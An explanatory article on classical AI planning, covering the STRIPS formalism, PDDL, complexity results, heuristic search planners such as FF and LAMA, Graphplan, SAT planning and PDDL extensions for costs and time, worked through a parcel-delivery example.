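# Automated planning and its use in cyberattacks

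## States, actions, goals and plans

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program, called a planner, takes a description of the situation, the goal and the available actions, and returns a sequence called a plan. *AI Planning, Part I* (Torralba, 2021), a set of university course slides, lists puzzles, deliveries, chemical synthesis, business processes and network security testing as uses. In security testing, the planner receives the layout of the network and the location of sensitive data, and returns the steps an intruder could take to reach that data. The same ideas apply to delivering a parcel, which is an easier example to follow.

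A planner differs from a fixed script, whose steps a programmer has written beforehand. A delivery script that begins with "drive to A" drives to A even when the parcel is somewhere else. A planner also differs from a program that has learned a reaction to each situation. Training by trial and error can produce such a program, which then needs no description of what its actions do. But it is trained for a particular goal, and a new goal usually means more training. A planner needs someone to write down what each action requires and what it changes, and it then has to compute a plan, sometimes for a long time. However, the same planner can handle a new starting point, a new goal or an entirely new subject. Torralba contrasts this with Deep Blue, the chess computer, which played chess superbly but could do nothing else and took a great deal of expert engineering.

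### The formal definition

Torralba defines a planning problem as four things, written (P, A, I, G):

- P is a finite set of facts, each of which is either true or false at any moment.
- I is the starting state, the set of facts that are true at the outset.
- G is the goal, the set of facts that must be true at the end.
- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(a), the facts it adds, add(a), and the facts it deletes, del(a). No fact may be in both add(a) and del(a).

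A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Formally it is a subset of P: the facts in the subset are true and all the others are false. An action is applicable in a state s only if s contains every one of its preconditions. Taking the action then produces the new state

(s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

that is, the old state plus the added facts, minus the deleted ones. Every fact that the action does not mention stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each is applicable in the state that the previous one left behind, and after which all the facts in G are true.

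Suppose that three towns, A, B and C, lie on a line in that order. A van is at B, and a parcel at A must get to C. Seven possible facts describe this world: the van is at A, at B or at C; the parcel is at A, at B, at C or in the van. The ten actions are four drives between neighbouring towns, plus loading and unloading the parcel in each town. Driving from B to A has the precondition "van at B", adds "van at A" and deletes "van at B". Loading at A has the preconditions "van at A" and "parcel at A", adds "parcel in van" and deletes "parcel at A". The starting state is {van at B, parcel at A} and the goal is {parcel at C}.

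| Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | van at B, parcel at A |
| drive to A | van at A, parcel at A |
| load | van at A, parcel in van |
| drive to B | van at B, parcel in van |
| drive to C | van at C, parcel in van |
| unload | van at C, parcel at C |

No plan can have fewer than five actions, because the parcel must be loaded and unloaded, the van needs one drive to reach it, and getting from A to C takes two more. The goal doesn't specify where the van ends up, so three states satisfy it. This plan ends in the one with the van at C.

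Planners do not read English, and most of them take their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL. The loading action looks like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - town)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?t) (parcel-at ?p ?t))
  :effect (and (in-van ?p) (not (parcel-at ?p ?t))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, so one definition covers every parcel and every town. PDDL has no separate delete list and instead uses the word "not" inside the effect, as set out in the language's original manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998). A PDDL problem is split into a domain file, which holds the kinds of fact and the actions common to all van problems, and a problem file, which holds the particular towns and parcels, the starting state and the goal. Ghallab and colleagues wanted the notation to express only the "physics" of a domain, without advice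 about which action to try when. This keeps the language neutral between planners and leaves each planner to choose how to search the possible states.

### How many states, and how hard the problem is

The van can be in three places and the parcel in four, which makes 12 states. The seven facts have 2^7 = 128 subsets, but the other 116 describe impossible situations, such as the van being in two towns at once, and no sequence of actions reaches them from a valid starting state. With only 12 states, a person can draw them all on paper and find the shortest plan by looking.

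With ten towns and ten parcels, the van can be in any of the ten towns and each parcel can be in any town or in the van, so there are 10 × 11^10 states, about 260 billion. The description is barely longer, because the 218 possible actions on a line of ten towns are all instances of the same three definitions. A computer that examined a million states a second would need three days to examine them all, and storing them would take 1.3 terabytes even at five bytes per state, which is just about feasible. With twenty towns and twenty parcels there are roughly 5.6 × 10^27 states, and the same computer would need more than a hundred trillion years. Planners therefore build states only as they need them, and most of the skill in designing a planner is in choosing which states to build.

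Probably no method can avoid this difficulty for every problem. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, however long the program runs. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it, which makes it as hard as any of them.

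The first half of Bylander's proof shows that planning belongs to PSPACE, even though a shortest plan may be far too long to write down. (In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.) Bylander's procedure never stores the plan. To find out whether some sequence of at most N actions leads from one state to another, it tries every possible state as a halfway point and asks the same question about each half, with N/2 in place of N. With n facts there are 2^n states, so about n halvings bring the question down to a single action. The procedure is extremely slow, but it holds only about n states in memory at a time. For the other half, Bylander took a Turing machine, a simple abstract model of a computer, and turned each of its possible steps into a planning action. A planner that quickly solved every planning problem could therefore quickly solve every problem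 that a computer can solve in limited memory. Theorists do not expect such a planner to exist, though Bylander pointed out that nobody had proved it impossible.

Bylander showed that planning remains PSPACE-complete even when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The complexity is still unknown for actions with a single precondition and a single effect, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>*. The answer depends largely on whether such simple actions can force very long plans. Using a program that solves logical constraints, Edelkamp and colleagues established that the most actions a solvable problem can require is 29 with five facts and 39 with six. The six-fact case took about two weeks of computing.

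Planning becomes easy if actions never delete facts and no precondition requires a fact to be false, because taking one action then can't prevent a later one. A program can keep applying every applicable action until nothing new becomes true, then check whether the goal is now true. Real problems rarely meet these conditions, since a van that drives from B to A is no longer at B, but a version simplified to meet them is quick to solve and helps guide the search on the full problem.

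Bylander found these results "not encouraging" for planners meant to handle any subject, but they concern the worst case. Difficulty also depends on the kind of plan required. In satisficing planning any valid plan will do, while optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest cost or the fewest actions. A valid plan for the ten parcels is easy to write by hand, since fetching them one at a time takes at most 200 actions. Torralba notes that in logistics, the general family of delivery problems, finding some plan is easy in the technical sense, while finding a shortest one is NP-complete, a level of difficulty at which no known method is fast on every case. The two kinds of planning use largely different techniques, and satisficing planners can handle much larger problems.

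A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A few lines of code can check a returned plan by stepping through it and testing each precondition. Completeness matters most when the planner finds no plan. If a complete planner finishes without finding one, the goal is unreachable, whereas an incomplete planner may have missed a plan that exists. Both properties are relative to the description of the problem. If the drive action does not delete "van at B" when the van leaves B, a sound planner may return a plan that uses the van in two towns at once.

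### What classical planning assumes

The definition above is that of classical planning, and it leaves out a good deal of the world. Its assumptions, with the way a real delivery breaks each of them, are these:

- The planner has the starting state in full. A real dispatcher may not know which depot the parcel is in.
- Every action has one certain outcome. Vans break down, and roads turn out to be closed.
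- Nothing changes except through the planned actions. In a real depot a colleague may move the parcel overnight.
- There is one agent, taking one action at a time. Delivery firms run many vans at once, and their competitors run others.
- Actions take no time. A real drive takes hours, and the depot may shut before the van arrives.
- Facts are simply true or false. Fuel and money come in amounts, and the van can run short of either.

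Later work has relaxed each of the assumptions of classical planning, which usually makes the problem harder. Classical planning is still used partly because it approximates many tasks well, and partly because methods developed for it also apply to the less restricted versions.

### From Shakey to the planning competition

The assumptions go back to Shakey, a robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California built and programmed between 1966 and 1972. It was a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers, and it rolled between rooms and pushed boxes. The researchers named it Shakey because the camera shook whenever it moved. SRI's *The man, the myth, the legend* describes it as the first AI-based mobile robot to accomplish a task without step-by-step instructions.

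*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a planner called the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. An earlier SRI system, by Cordell Green, treated planning as theorem proving and ran into the frame problem. The programmer had to state both what each action changed and everything it left alone. A rule that the robot moves needed a companion rule that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and so on for every other relation. Fikes and Nilsson listed only the changes and assumed that everything else stayed the same. Their description of pushing an object from m to n requires the robot and the object to be at m, deletes both of those facts, and adds that the robot and the object are at n. In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they called this convention arguably the work's key technical contribution, but conceded that their original version was "vague and flawed" and that others took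 years to make it precise. The name STRIPS now refers to this way of describing actions rather than to the program.

According to the retrospective, carrying out a plan often left Shakey in a different state from the one the planner had predicted, so the team had to add a monitor that checked progress after each step and triggered replanning when the old plan no longer fitted.

For a long time each planner had its own notation, which made comparisons awkward. To fix that, a committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale wrote PDDL for a 1998 contest, hoping researchers would share problems and test their planners on the same ones. The contest became the International Planning Competition, which has run every two or three years since and has added tracks beyond classical planning, for problems involving numbers, probabilities and learning. Its *International Epistemic Planning Competition* page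 announced a first track for 2026 on epistemic planning, which deals with what agents know as well as what is true.

Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* that 23 teams submitted 65 entries to the classical track in 2023. The problems included Rubik's cube, a shifting labyrinth and the layout of circuits on quantum computers. In the optimal part, each planner had half an hour and eight gibibytes of memory per problem. The winner, Ragnarok, which combines several planners, solved 77 problems, while a baseline that searched without any guidance toward the goal solved 50. The gap understates what guidance can do, since half the entrants lost points because they handled one PDDL feature badly or not at all. Taitler and colleagues also warn against using the ranking to judge which techniques are best.

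## How a planner searches for a plan

Most classical planners search forward from the starting state. The planner finds the actions applicable there, works out the state each would produce, and adds those states to a list. It then picks a state from the list and repeats the process, which researchers call expanding the state, until it picks one in which the goal holds. The planner records the action that produced each state, so it can recover the plan by following these records back to the start.

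The amount of work depends on the rule for picking the next state. Breadth-first search, the simplest rule, always picks the earliest-found state that it has not yet expanded. It covers every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. In the van problem (van at B, parcel at A, to be delivered to C), seven states lie within four actions of the start, and breadth-first search expands all seven before it picks the goal state, five actions away. This is practical for the van problem's 12 states but not for a problem with 260 billion.

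### A\* and greedy best-first search

A heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, gives the search a direction. The standard way to use one is the A\* algorithm, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. All three worked at SRI, and Nilsson later co-wrote STRIPS. For each state n on its list, A\* computes

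f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimated cost from n to the goal. A\* always expands the state with the lowest f. If it later finds a cheaper route to a state it has already expanded, it puts that state back on the list. It stops when it picks a goal state for expansion, which can be some time after it first generates one.

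Hart and colleagues used the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities, with the straight-line distance to the destination as h. No road is shorter than the straight line, so this estimate is never too high. Such a heuristic is called admissible, and Hart and colleagues proved that A\* with an admissible heuristic always finds a shortest route if any route exists. Suppose the shortest route is 10 km long and A\* is about to stop at a goal state it reached by a 12 km route. Until A\* has followed the shortest route to its end, some state on that route is still waiting on the list with its correct g. Its h is no higher than the true remaining distance, so its f is at most 10. A\* picks the state with the lowest f, so it would have picked that state before the goal state, whose f is 12.

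They called an estimate consistent if no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. They also proved that, with a consistent estimate, no other algorithm that has the same information and guarantees a lowest-cost route expands fewer states than A\*. Guaranteeing a lowest-cost plan can still take a lot of searching. A\* has to expand every state it can reach whose f is below the cost of that plan, because any of those states might lead to a plan with a lower cost.

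Greedy best-first search drops g and always expands the state with the lowest h. It usually reaches a goal much sooner. On a finite problem, it will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory, because it keeps every state it generates and eventually expands them all. It does not guarantee a short plan. Weighted A\* lies between A\* and greedy search and uses f(n) = g(n) + W × h(n) for some W greater than 1. If h is admissible, the plan's cost is at most W times the minimum.

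### Estimates from a problem without deletions

A road map comes with distances, but a general-purpose planner has to estimate the distance to the goal from the problem description alone. The most successful method is to solve an easier version of the problem in which actions add facts but never delete them. Every plan for the real problem also works in the easier version, so the shortest plan for the easier version can't be longer than the shortest real plan. Its length would therefore be an admissible heuristic.

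In the van problem, that plan has four actions: drive to A, load, drive to C and unload. The real plan has a fifth, the drive from A back to B. The shorter plan omits it because the fact "van at B" was never deleted.

Computing this length exactly is NP-hard, so planners approximate it. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, gave each fact p a cost from the current state s. The cost is 0 if p is already true in s. Otherwise it is

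cost(p) = the minimum, over all actions a that add p, of 1 + cost(pre(a))

The planner starts with every untrue fact at infinity and keeps lowering the costs until none changes, which is quick. The formula leaves open how to combine the costs when an action has several preconditions or the goal has several facts. The max heuristic takes the highest of the individual costs, and the additive heuristic takes their sum. From the van's starting state they give:

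| Fact | Max | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| van at B, parcel at A | 0 | 0 |
| van at A | 1 | 1 |
| van at C | 1 | 1 |
| parcel in van | 2 | 2 |
| parcel at C | 3 | 4 |

The max and additive heuristics differ at the last step, unloading at C, which requires "van at C" (estimated distance 1) and "parcel in van" (estimated distance 2). The max heuristic takes the larger distance and adds one for unloading, giving 2 + 1 = 3, while the additive heuristic adds one to the sum, giving 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The true distance is 5, so both estimates are too low here.

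The max heuristic is always admissible, because any plan that achieves a set of facts must also achieve the hardest of them. The additive heuristic is not, because it counts shared work more than once. If a second parcel at A is also bound for C, the additive heuristic counts 4 for each parcel and gives 8, as if the van made a separate trip for each. The true answer is 7, because one trip serves both. With ten parcels, the additive estimate is 40 and the true answer is 23, while the max heuristic still gives 3.

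An estimate that is too high can make A\* return a plan that doesn't have the lowest cost. Suppose a courier will carry the two parcels from A to C at a cost of 8, while the van can do it for 7. Hiring the courier reaches the goal, so f = 8 + 0 = 8. Driving the van to A costs 1 and leaves an additive estimate of 8, so f = 9, and driving it to C also gives 9. A\* therefore picks the courier and returns a plan that costs 8 instead of 7, so an optimal planner has to avoid the additive heuristic. The max heuristic never overestimates, but on large problems its estimates are so low that they do little to guide A\*.

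For satisficing planning the additive heuristic is still good. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) reports a test of 19 standard heuristics on 720 problems from the 2023 competition, in which the additive one solved the most, 352. (The same work presents a heuristic written by a language model that solved 368.)

Bonet and Geffner used the additive heuristic in a planner called HSP, which moved from each state to the neighbour with the lowest estimate and restarted when it got stuck. At the first planning competition, in 1998, HSP solved 82 of the 140 problems in the opening round, while its three rivals each solved 63 or 64, though HSP was often slower. It was not complete, because it could keep moving between states without ever finding a plan, even when one existed. Its successor, HSP2, replaced this search method with weighted A\* and set W to 5.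 Values between 2 and 10 made little difference.

### FF, Fast Downward and LAMA

FF, short for Fast-Forward, corrects the double counting. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, showed that a planner can quickly extract a plan from the problem without deletions. The planner works backwards from the goal, picks an action for each fact it needs, and counts the actions. It counts the drive to A once for both parcels, so FF's estimate for the two-parcel problem is 6. The extracted plan is not always the shortest, so FF's heuristic can still overestimate.

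FF uses a search method that Hoffmann and Nebel call enforced hill-climbing. In the van problem with one parcel, the estimate at the start is 4. It stays at 4 whether the van drives to A or the wrong way, to C, although the true distances are then 4 and 6. The estimates are equal because the heuristic ignores deletions, so the van still counts as being at C after it has left to fetch the parcel. Since neither move lowers the estimate, FF runs a breadth-first search from the current state until it finds a state with a strictly lower estimate. Here that state is two actions away, with the parcel loaded at A and an estimate of 3. FF takes both actions, never reconsiders them, and continues through states with estimates of 2, 1 and 0.

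FF also uses the extracted plan to choose which actions to try, considering only "helpful actions", roughly those that achieve something the plan needs at its first step. If the hill-climbing fails, FF starts again with a complete best-first search. FF beat all the other fully automatic planners at the 2000 competition, and by 2004 heuristics of this kind were in 12 of the 13 competing planners that did not guarantee optimal plans.

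Fast Downward, which Helmert (2006) describes in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, first replaces the separate true-or-false facts with variables that can take several values. The van's position has three values and the parcel's has four. The planner then works out which variables depend on which. Here the parcel can't move without the van, but the van can move alone. The causal graph heuristic uses these dependencies to solve a small problem for the parcel, adding the van's trips as they are needed. It counts one drive to A, one load, two drives to C and one unload. The total of 5 matches the true distance because the calculation keeps track of where the van is.

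No heuristic is best for every problem, so Fast Downward can use several at once. It keeps a separate queue for each, sorted by that heuristic alone, and expands states from the queues in turn. This works better than combining the estimates by sum or maximum, which would let a bad heuristic spoil a good one. When one heuristic gives the same value to thousands of states, another may still separate them. Additional queues hold only the states that promising actions lead to, which applies FF's idea without the risk of permanently discarding the other states. Fast Downward also waits to compute a state's estimate until it expands that state, and uses the estimate of the preceding state in the meantime. This saves much time when each state has thousands of successors.

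LAMA builds on Fast Downward and adds landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the delivery example, the landmarks include the van being at A, the parcel being in the van, the van being at C, and the parcel being at C. One way to test a fact is to remove every action that adds it and check whether the goal is still reachable when the remaining actions' deletions are ignored. Without the actions that bring the van to A, the parcel can't be loaded even in this easier problem, so "van at A" is a landmark. The test is fast and never reports a false landmark, but it can miss some.

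LAMA's estimate is the number of landmarks still to be achieved, which is four at the start of the van problem. A landmark counts again if the plan has undone it and still needs it, as when the van leaves C with the parcel undelivered. Richter and Westphal (2010), in *The LAMA Planner*, call this a pseudo-heuristic because it depends on the path to a state as well as the state itself. LAMA alternates between a landmark queue and a queue for FF's heuristic. It starts with a greedy search to find a plan quickly, then runs weighted A\* with smaller and smaller weights until time runs out, keeping the best plan. Richter and Westphal found that using landmarks improved results, but including action costs in the estimates did not. In some domains, a search that ignored costs solved far more problems.

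Optimal planners use landmarks in a different form. The LM-cut heuristic finds sets of actions such that every plan must include at least one action from each set. It then adds up the lowest action cost in each set, without counting any cost twice. The total is a lower bound on the cost of any plan, so it is suitable for A\*.

### Graphplan and planning as satisfiability

The main alternative to searching through states is to fix a number of steps k and check whether any plan fits within it. Graphplan, which Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst published in 1995, does this by building a graph in layers. Layer 0 holds the facts true at the start, and each later layer holds every fact that could be true one step later. Graphplan also marks pairs of facts or actions that exclude each other. The van can't be at A and C at once, and two actions clash if one deletes a fact the other requires or adds.

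If Graphplan ignored the exclusions, "parcel at C" would appear in layer 3 of the van problem, which is the value of the max heuristic. With the exclusions it appears in layer 5, because they rule out the parcel being in the van at C until the van has had time to get there from A. Once a layer contains all the goal facts and no two of them exclude each other, Graphplan works backwards to choose compatible actions. If it fails, it adds a layer and tries again. Graphplan minimises the number of steps, but actions that do not interfere can share a step, so the plan may have more actions than necessary. FF's heuristic comes from running Graphplan on the problem without deletions, where there are no exclusions and the backward pass never has to undo a choice.

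Planning as satisfiability, which Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed in 1992, turns the same question into a logical formula. The formula has one true-or-false variable for each fact at each moment and one for each action at each step. With k = 5 the van problem needs 7 × 6 = 42 variables for facts and 10 × 5 = 50 for actions. The formula requires that

- the starting facts hold at moment 0 and the goal holds at moment k;
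- an action taken at a step has its preconditions true just before and its effects in place just after;
- a fact changes only if some action at that step changes it;
- actions that interfere do not share a step.

A general-purpose program called a SAT solver then looks for values that satisfy the whole formula. It finds none for k = 1 to 4, which proves that no plan fits into four steps. For k = 5 it finds values, and the action variables that are true make up the plan. When no plan exists, none of the formulas has a solution, so the planner needs a limit on k to know when to stop. In the van problem the limit is 11, since a shortest plan never visits any of the 12 states twice.

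With this approach, every improvement in SAT solvers improves planning too. In satisficing planning, this has not made research on planning methods superfluous, although Hoffmann and Nebel recall that Kautz and Selman predicted in 1999 that it would. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023 on the same modern computers, with half an hour and four gibibytes of memory per problem. The best SAT-based planner, Madagascar from 2014, solved 380 of the 1,260 problems, while Mercury, a heuristic search planner from the same year, solved 819.

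### How far planners get

*Planner Museum* also gives the best available measure of progress. HSP solved 37 problems and FF solved 537, more than any other planner released before 2008. LAMA's 2011 version solved 781, Saarplan from 2018 solved 926, and Levitron from 2023 solved 953. Since 2008 each competition has produced a planner better than all its predecessors, but some old planners are still the best in particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 problems in a domain called Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner, including most of those from 2023, solved more than 20. Lequen and colleagues count only solved problems because that is the only measure every planner of the period tried to maximise, and some recent planners solve slightly fewer problems in order to run faster or find shorter plans.

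Progress was harder to see at the 2023 competition. In the satisficing part, the score for each solved problem was the cost of a reference plan divided by the cost of the planner's plan, so a plan that matched the reference cost scored 1. Scorpion Maidu and Levitron shared first place with about 72 points out of a possible 140, and LAMA, which the organisers ran only as a baseline, scored 69. In the agile part, which rewarded speed within five minutes, LAMA scored higher than every competitor. This is partly because some entries still had bugs. In *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, Fišer and Pommerening (2023) describe the event as "(also) a programming competition".

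Optimal planning is much more limited. LM-cut, the organisers' second baseline in the optimal part, solved 34 problems, whereas A\* without a heuristic solved 50. LM-cut scored zero on Rubik's cube, whose actions have effects that depend on the situation, but it also did worse than A\* on protein folding and on a puzzle with sliding robots. Computing a good estimate for every state takes time, and on some problems a planner does better by expanding many states quickly.

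The ranking of optimal planners also changes with the test. Scorpion, which runs A\* with estimates from many simplified versions of the problem, solved 74 problems in the competition. SymK, which handles large sets of states at once in a compact logical form, solved 37. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* (2025) tested both on 240 problems from eight mostly transport-like domains, where SymK solved 154 and Scorpion 140. Problem size limits planners more than either ranking suggests. *LeanPlan* (2026), which is mainly about heuristics written by language models, includes results on 595 large problems from the 2023 competition's learning track. Given 300 seconds per problem, A\* solved 7 of them with the LM-cut heuristic and 13 with the strongest standard heuristic.

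Planners that first learn about a domain from small examples have recently overtaken general planners in some domains. Taitler and colleagues report that the winner of the 2023 learning track scored 508 points out of 900, while the general planner LAMA scored 518. Two years later, *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression* presented Moose, a program that derives general rules from small solved problems. On a test of 720 large problems, Moose solved more than 719 on average over repeated runs, and LAMA solved 558. However, all eight domains in that test have simple strategies that work for problems of any size. The 2023 learning track included Sokoban, a PSPACE-complete box-pushing puzzle that probably has no such strategy.

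### Where heuristic search fails

Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, so the success of heuristics that ignore deletions must come from the problems researchers have tried. Hoffmann and Nebel acknowledged this, noting that they had developed FF on eight familiar domains and that they thought almost none of the existing benchmarks was particularly hard. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analysed 30 benchmark domains to find out what they had in common. He estimated the distance to the goal by the exact length of the shortest plan when deletions are ignored, and studied how this estimate rises and falls across the state space.

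One obstacle is a region where the estimate gives no direction, either because all neighbouring states have the same value or because every way out leads through higher ones. The start of the van problem is a small example. In 12 of the 30 domains, the distance to a better state has a fixed limit however large the problem becomes, so FF's search would be fast at any size if it had the exact estimate. In the other domains this distance can grow with the problem, and breadth-first search soon becomes impossible. Hoffmann also compared the exact estimate with the one FF computes and found that they behave much alike in many domains. His results describe the worst case in each domain, so a planner may still do well on the problems in a competition.

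Some problems are too large for most planners to even begin searching. Most planners first replace the variables in each PDDL action with every possible combination of objects, a step called grounding. An action with five variables and a hundred candidates for each has ten billion versions. The Labyrinth domain of 2023, a maze whose walls shift between moves, is hard for this reason, and the winners of the satisficing part scored zero on it. In a domain about preparing sandwiches, the largest test problem of the learning track has 46,703,541 applicable actions in the starting state, according to *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026). A few planners, called lifted planners, keep the variables and work out applicable actions as they search. Powerlifted, which Levitron includes, nearly matched the best score on protein folding in 2023 but scored zero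 in four of the seven domains, including Labyrinth.

Optimal planners have an extra difficulty with plans that differ only in the order of their steps. In Slitherlink, a pencil puzzle in which the solver draws a closed loop, each problem has a single solution, but a planner can draw its lines in a huge number of equally good orders. Unless the planner detects that two unfinished plans are equivalent, A\* explores both.

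Dead ends, states from which the goal is unreachable, cause the most serious failures for a heuristic that ignores deletions, because the estimate can look normal there. Suppose the van has just enough fuel for the three drives needed to fetch the parcel and deliver it. If it drives to C first, it has fuel for two more drives but needs four, so it can no longer deliver the parcel. But without deletions the van never uses up its fuel, so the estimate at C is 4, the same as with a full tank. Hoffmann found that 24 of the 30 domains have no unrecognised dead ends of this kind. In the other six, a planner can spend most of its time exploring states from which no plan exists, and FF's hill-climbing can get trapped in one because it never takes back a move. All six come from benchmarks that researchers mostly chose to be solvable, and limits on fuel, money and time are common in real problems.

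## Planning under limits of cost, time and resources

Classical planning leaves out fuel, money and time, all of which limit real deliveries. Researchers extended PDDL in four steps to describe such limits, each step in time for a particular planning competition.

| Version | Competition | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL2.1 | 2002 | Numbers, measures of plan quality, actions that take time |
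| PDDL2.2 | 2004 | Facts that change at known times, facts that follow from other facts |
| PDDL3.0 | 2006 | Conditions on the whole course of a plan, preferences |
| PDDL3.1 | 2008 | Variables whose value is an object, a simple notation for action costs |

### Costs and quantities

The simplest limit is a cost on each action, and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. The lowest-cost plan may not be the shortest. Suppose a toll road runs straight from A to C and costs 5 to use, while every other action costs 1. The plan that uses the toll road has four actions and costs 8, while the original plan, which returns through B, has five actions and costs 5.

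PDDL2.1 could already express action costs with its general notation for numbers, but few planners supported that notation in full. The organisers of the 2008 International Planning Competition (IPC-2008) therefore defined a restricted version in their rules. Each problem has one total cost, which starts at zero and which actions can only increase. Preconditions and goals cannot refer to this total, so costs can make one plan better than another but can never make an action impossible. Modelling a fixed budget still requires the full notation. These restricted costs do not change the worst-case complexity of planning. Aghighi and Bäckström point out in *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* that it is PSPACE-complete whether all actions have positive costs or some have zero cost.

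Fuel is different, because a van without fuel can't drive. The 1998 version of PDDL had a notation for quantities, but neither of the first two competitions used it. Fox and Long (2003), in *pddl2.1*, settled on a standard form for the 2002 competition, which they organised. In that form, driving the van looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - town)
  :precondition (and (van-at ?from) (next-to ?from ?to)
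                     (>= (fuel) 1))
  :effect (and (not (van-at ?from)) (van-at ?to)
               (decrease (fuel) 1)))
```

Each drive uses one unit of fuel. Suppose the tank holds two units and starts full. The delivery takes three drives, so the van has to refuel on the way. If only town A has a pump, the plan grows from five actions to six:

| Action | Van | Parcel | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
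| (start) | B | A | 2 |
| drive to A | A | A | 1 |
| refuel | A | A | 2 |
| load | A | in van | 2 |
| drive to B | B | in van | 1 |
| drive to C | C | in van | 0 |
| unload | C | C | 0 |

If only C has a pump, no plan exists. If the van drives to A first, it arrives with one unit of fuel left, loads the parcel and gets back to B with an empty tank, one drive short of C. If it drives to C first and fills up, it needs both units to reach A, where it is stranded with the parcel on board.

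A complete planner also concludes that the goal is unreachable, after generating every state it can reach from the start and finding none that meets the goal. Three van positions, four parcel positions and three fuel levels make 36 combinations, but only 12 are reachable. In eight of these, the parcel is still at A. In three, it is in the van, which is at A or B. In the last, it is on the ground at B, and the van is there with no fuel.

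Numbers are convenient but unnecessary when there are only three fuel levels. Fox and Long show a version in PDDL's older notation in which "full", "half" and "empty" are objects and each drive moves a vehicle down one level. This approach becomes clumsy when one road uses 40 units and the next uses 30. But Malte Helmert, who wrote Fast Downward, showed in 2002 that general numbers make planning undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. An exhaustive search of a classical problem must end eventually because there are finitely many states, but it may never end if a quantity has no upper limit.

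In PDDL2.1, a problem can also include a metric, a line that defines how to judge a plan. The metric might be the total fuel used, or the truck's fuel plus twice the car's. Two problems with the same start and goal but different metrics can have quite different best plans. Many planners in the 2002 competition used the metric only to score the plan they had found, not to guide the search. Fox and Long considered this pragmatic but thought it could lead to poor plans.

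### Time, deadlines and conditions throughout

An action in PDDL2.1 can have a duration. Each of its conditions must hold at the start, at the end, or over the whole interval between, and each effect happens at the start or at the end. In one of Fox and Long's examples, a crane takes five units of time to load cargo onto a truck, which must stay in place the whole time. The cargo is off the ground as soon as loading begins but in the truck only when loading ends.

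Once actions take time they can overlap, and the planner may have to look for a plan that finishes early rather than one with few steps. Suppose each drive takes 60 minutes, refuelling takes 15, and loading and unloading take 10 each. The six actions of the plan above take 215 minutes if done one after another, but 205 if the van refuels while someone loads the parcel. Fox and Long restrict such overlaps with a rule they call "no moving targets", which forbids two actions from using the same value at the same instant if one of them is changing it. Loading and refuelling change different things, so they can start together.

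Quantities that change gradually during an action need careful modelling. In an example with a planetary rover, Fox and Long subtract the energy for a drive when the drive starts, and add the energy from a recharge only when the recharge ends. This cautious simplification prevents a planner from using energy that the rover might not have yet.

PDDL2.2, the language for the 2004 competition (IPC-4), added deadlines by letting a problem list facts that become true or false at given times whatever the planner does, such as a shop opening at 9 and closing at 20. Suppose that the van sets out at 14:00 and can unload at C only while the depot there is open, which is until 17:30. If the van refuels during loading, it finishes unloading at 17:25. If it does one thing at a time, it would finish at 17:35, so that plan is invalid. This relaxes the classical assumption that only the planned actions change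 anything, but only for changes whose times are known in advance. The competition's organisers kept their additions modest because everyone on the committee felt that PDDL2.1 was still a serious challenge for planners.

Preconditions and goals concern one state at a time. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) describes PDDL3.0, in which a problem can also restrict the entire sequence of states. The problem can require a condition to hold always, at some point, at most once, or within a certain time, or require one condition to come before or after another. If the van's tank must never be empty, the six-action plan fails because the van arrives at C with no fuel. No other plan works either, since any van that last refuelled at A uses both units to get to C.

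"At most once" allows a single unbroken period in which the condition is true. The van starts at B, and that counts as its one period there. If a rule says the van may be at B at most once, it cannot return there after leaving, and the delivery is impossible.

Gerevini and Long allow such conditions in the domain file, where they apply to every problem in the domain. They had in mind safety rules, legal requirements and operating procedures, which an agent can physically break but every valid plan must respect.

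### Preferences, and goals not worth reaching

The van's owner may want fuel in the tank at all times, but still want the delivery made if that isn't possible. In PDDL3.0, the owner can label the condition as a preference and set a penalty for breaking it. Breaking a preference never makes a plan invalid, but the penalty counts in the metric, where the planner can weigh it against everything else.

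If each action adds 1 to a plan's score and running out of fuel adds 3, the six-action plan is valid again and scores 6 + 3 = 9, where lower is better. If B also has a pump, the van can stop there on the way back and reach C with one unit of fuel left. That plan has seven actions and no penalty, so the planner chooses it with a score of 7. If the penalty were 0.5 instead of 3, the planner would skip the stop, because the six-action plan would score only 6.5.

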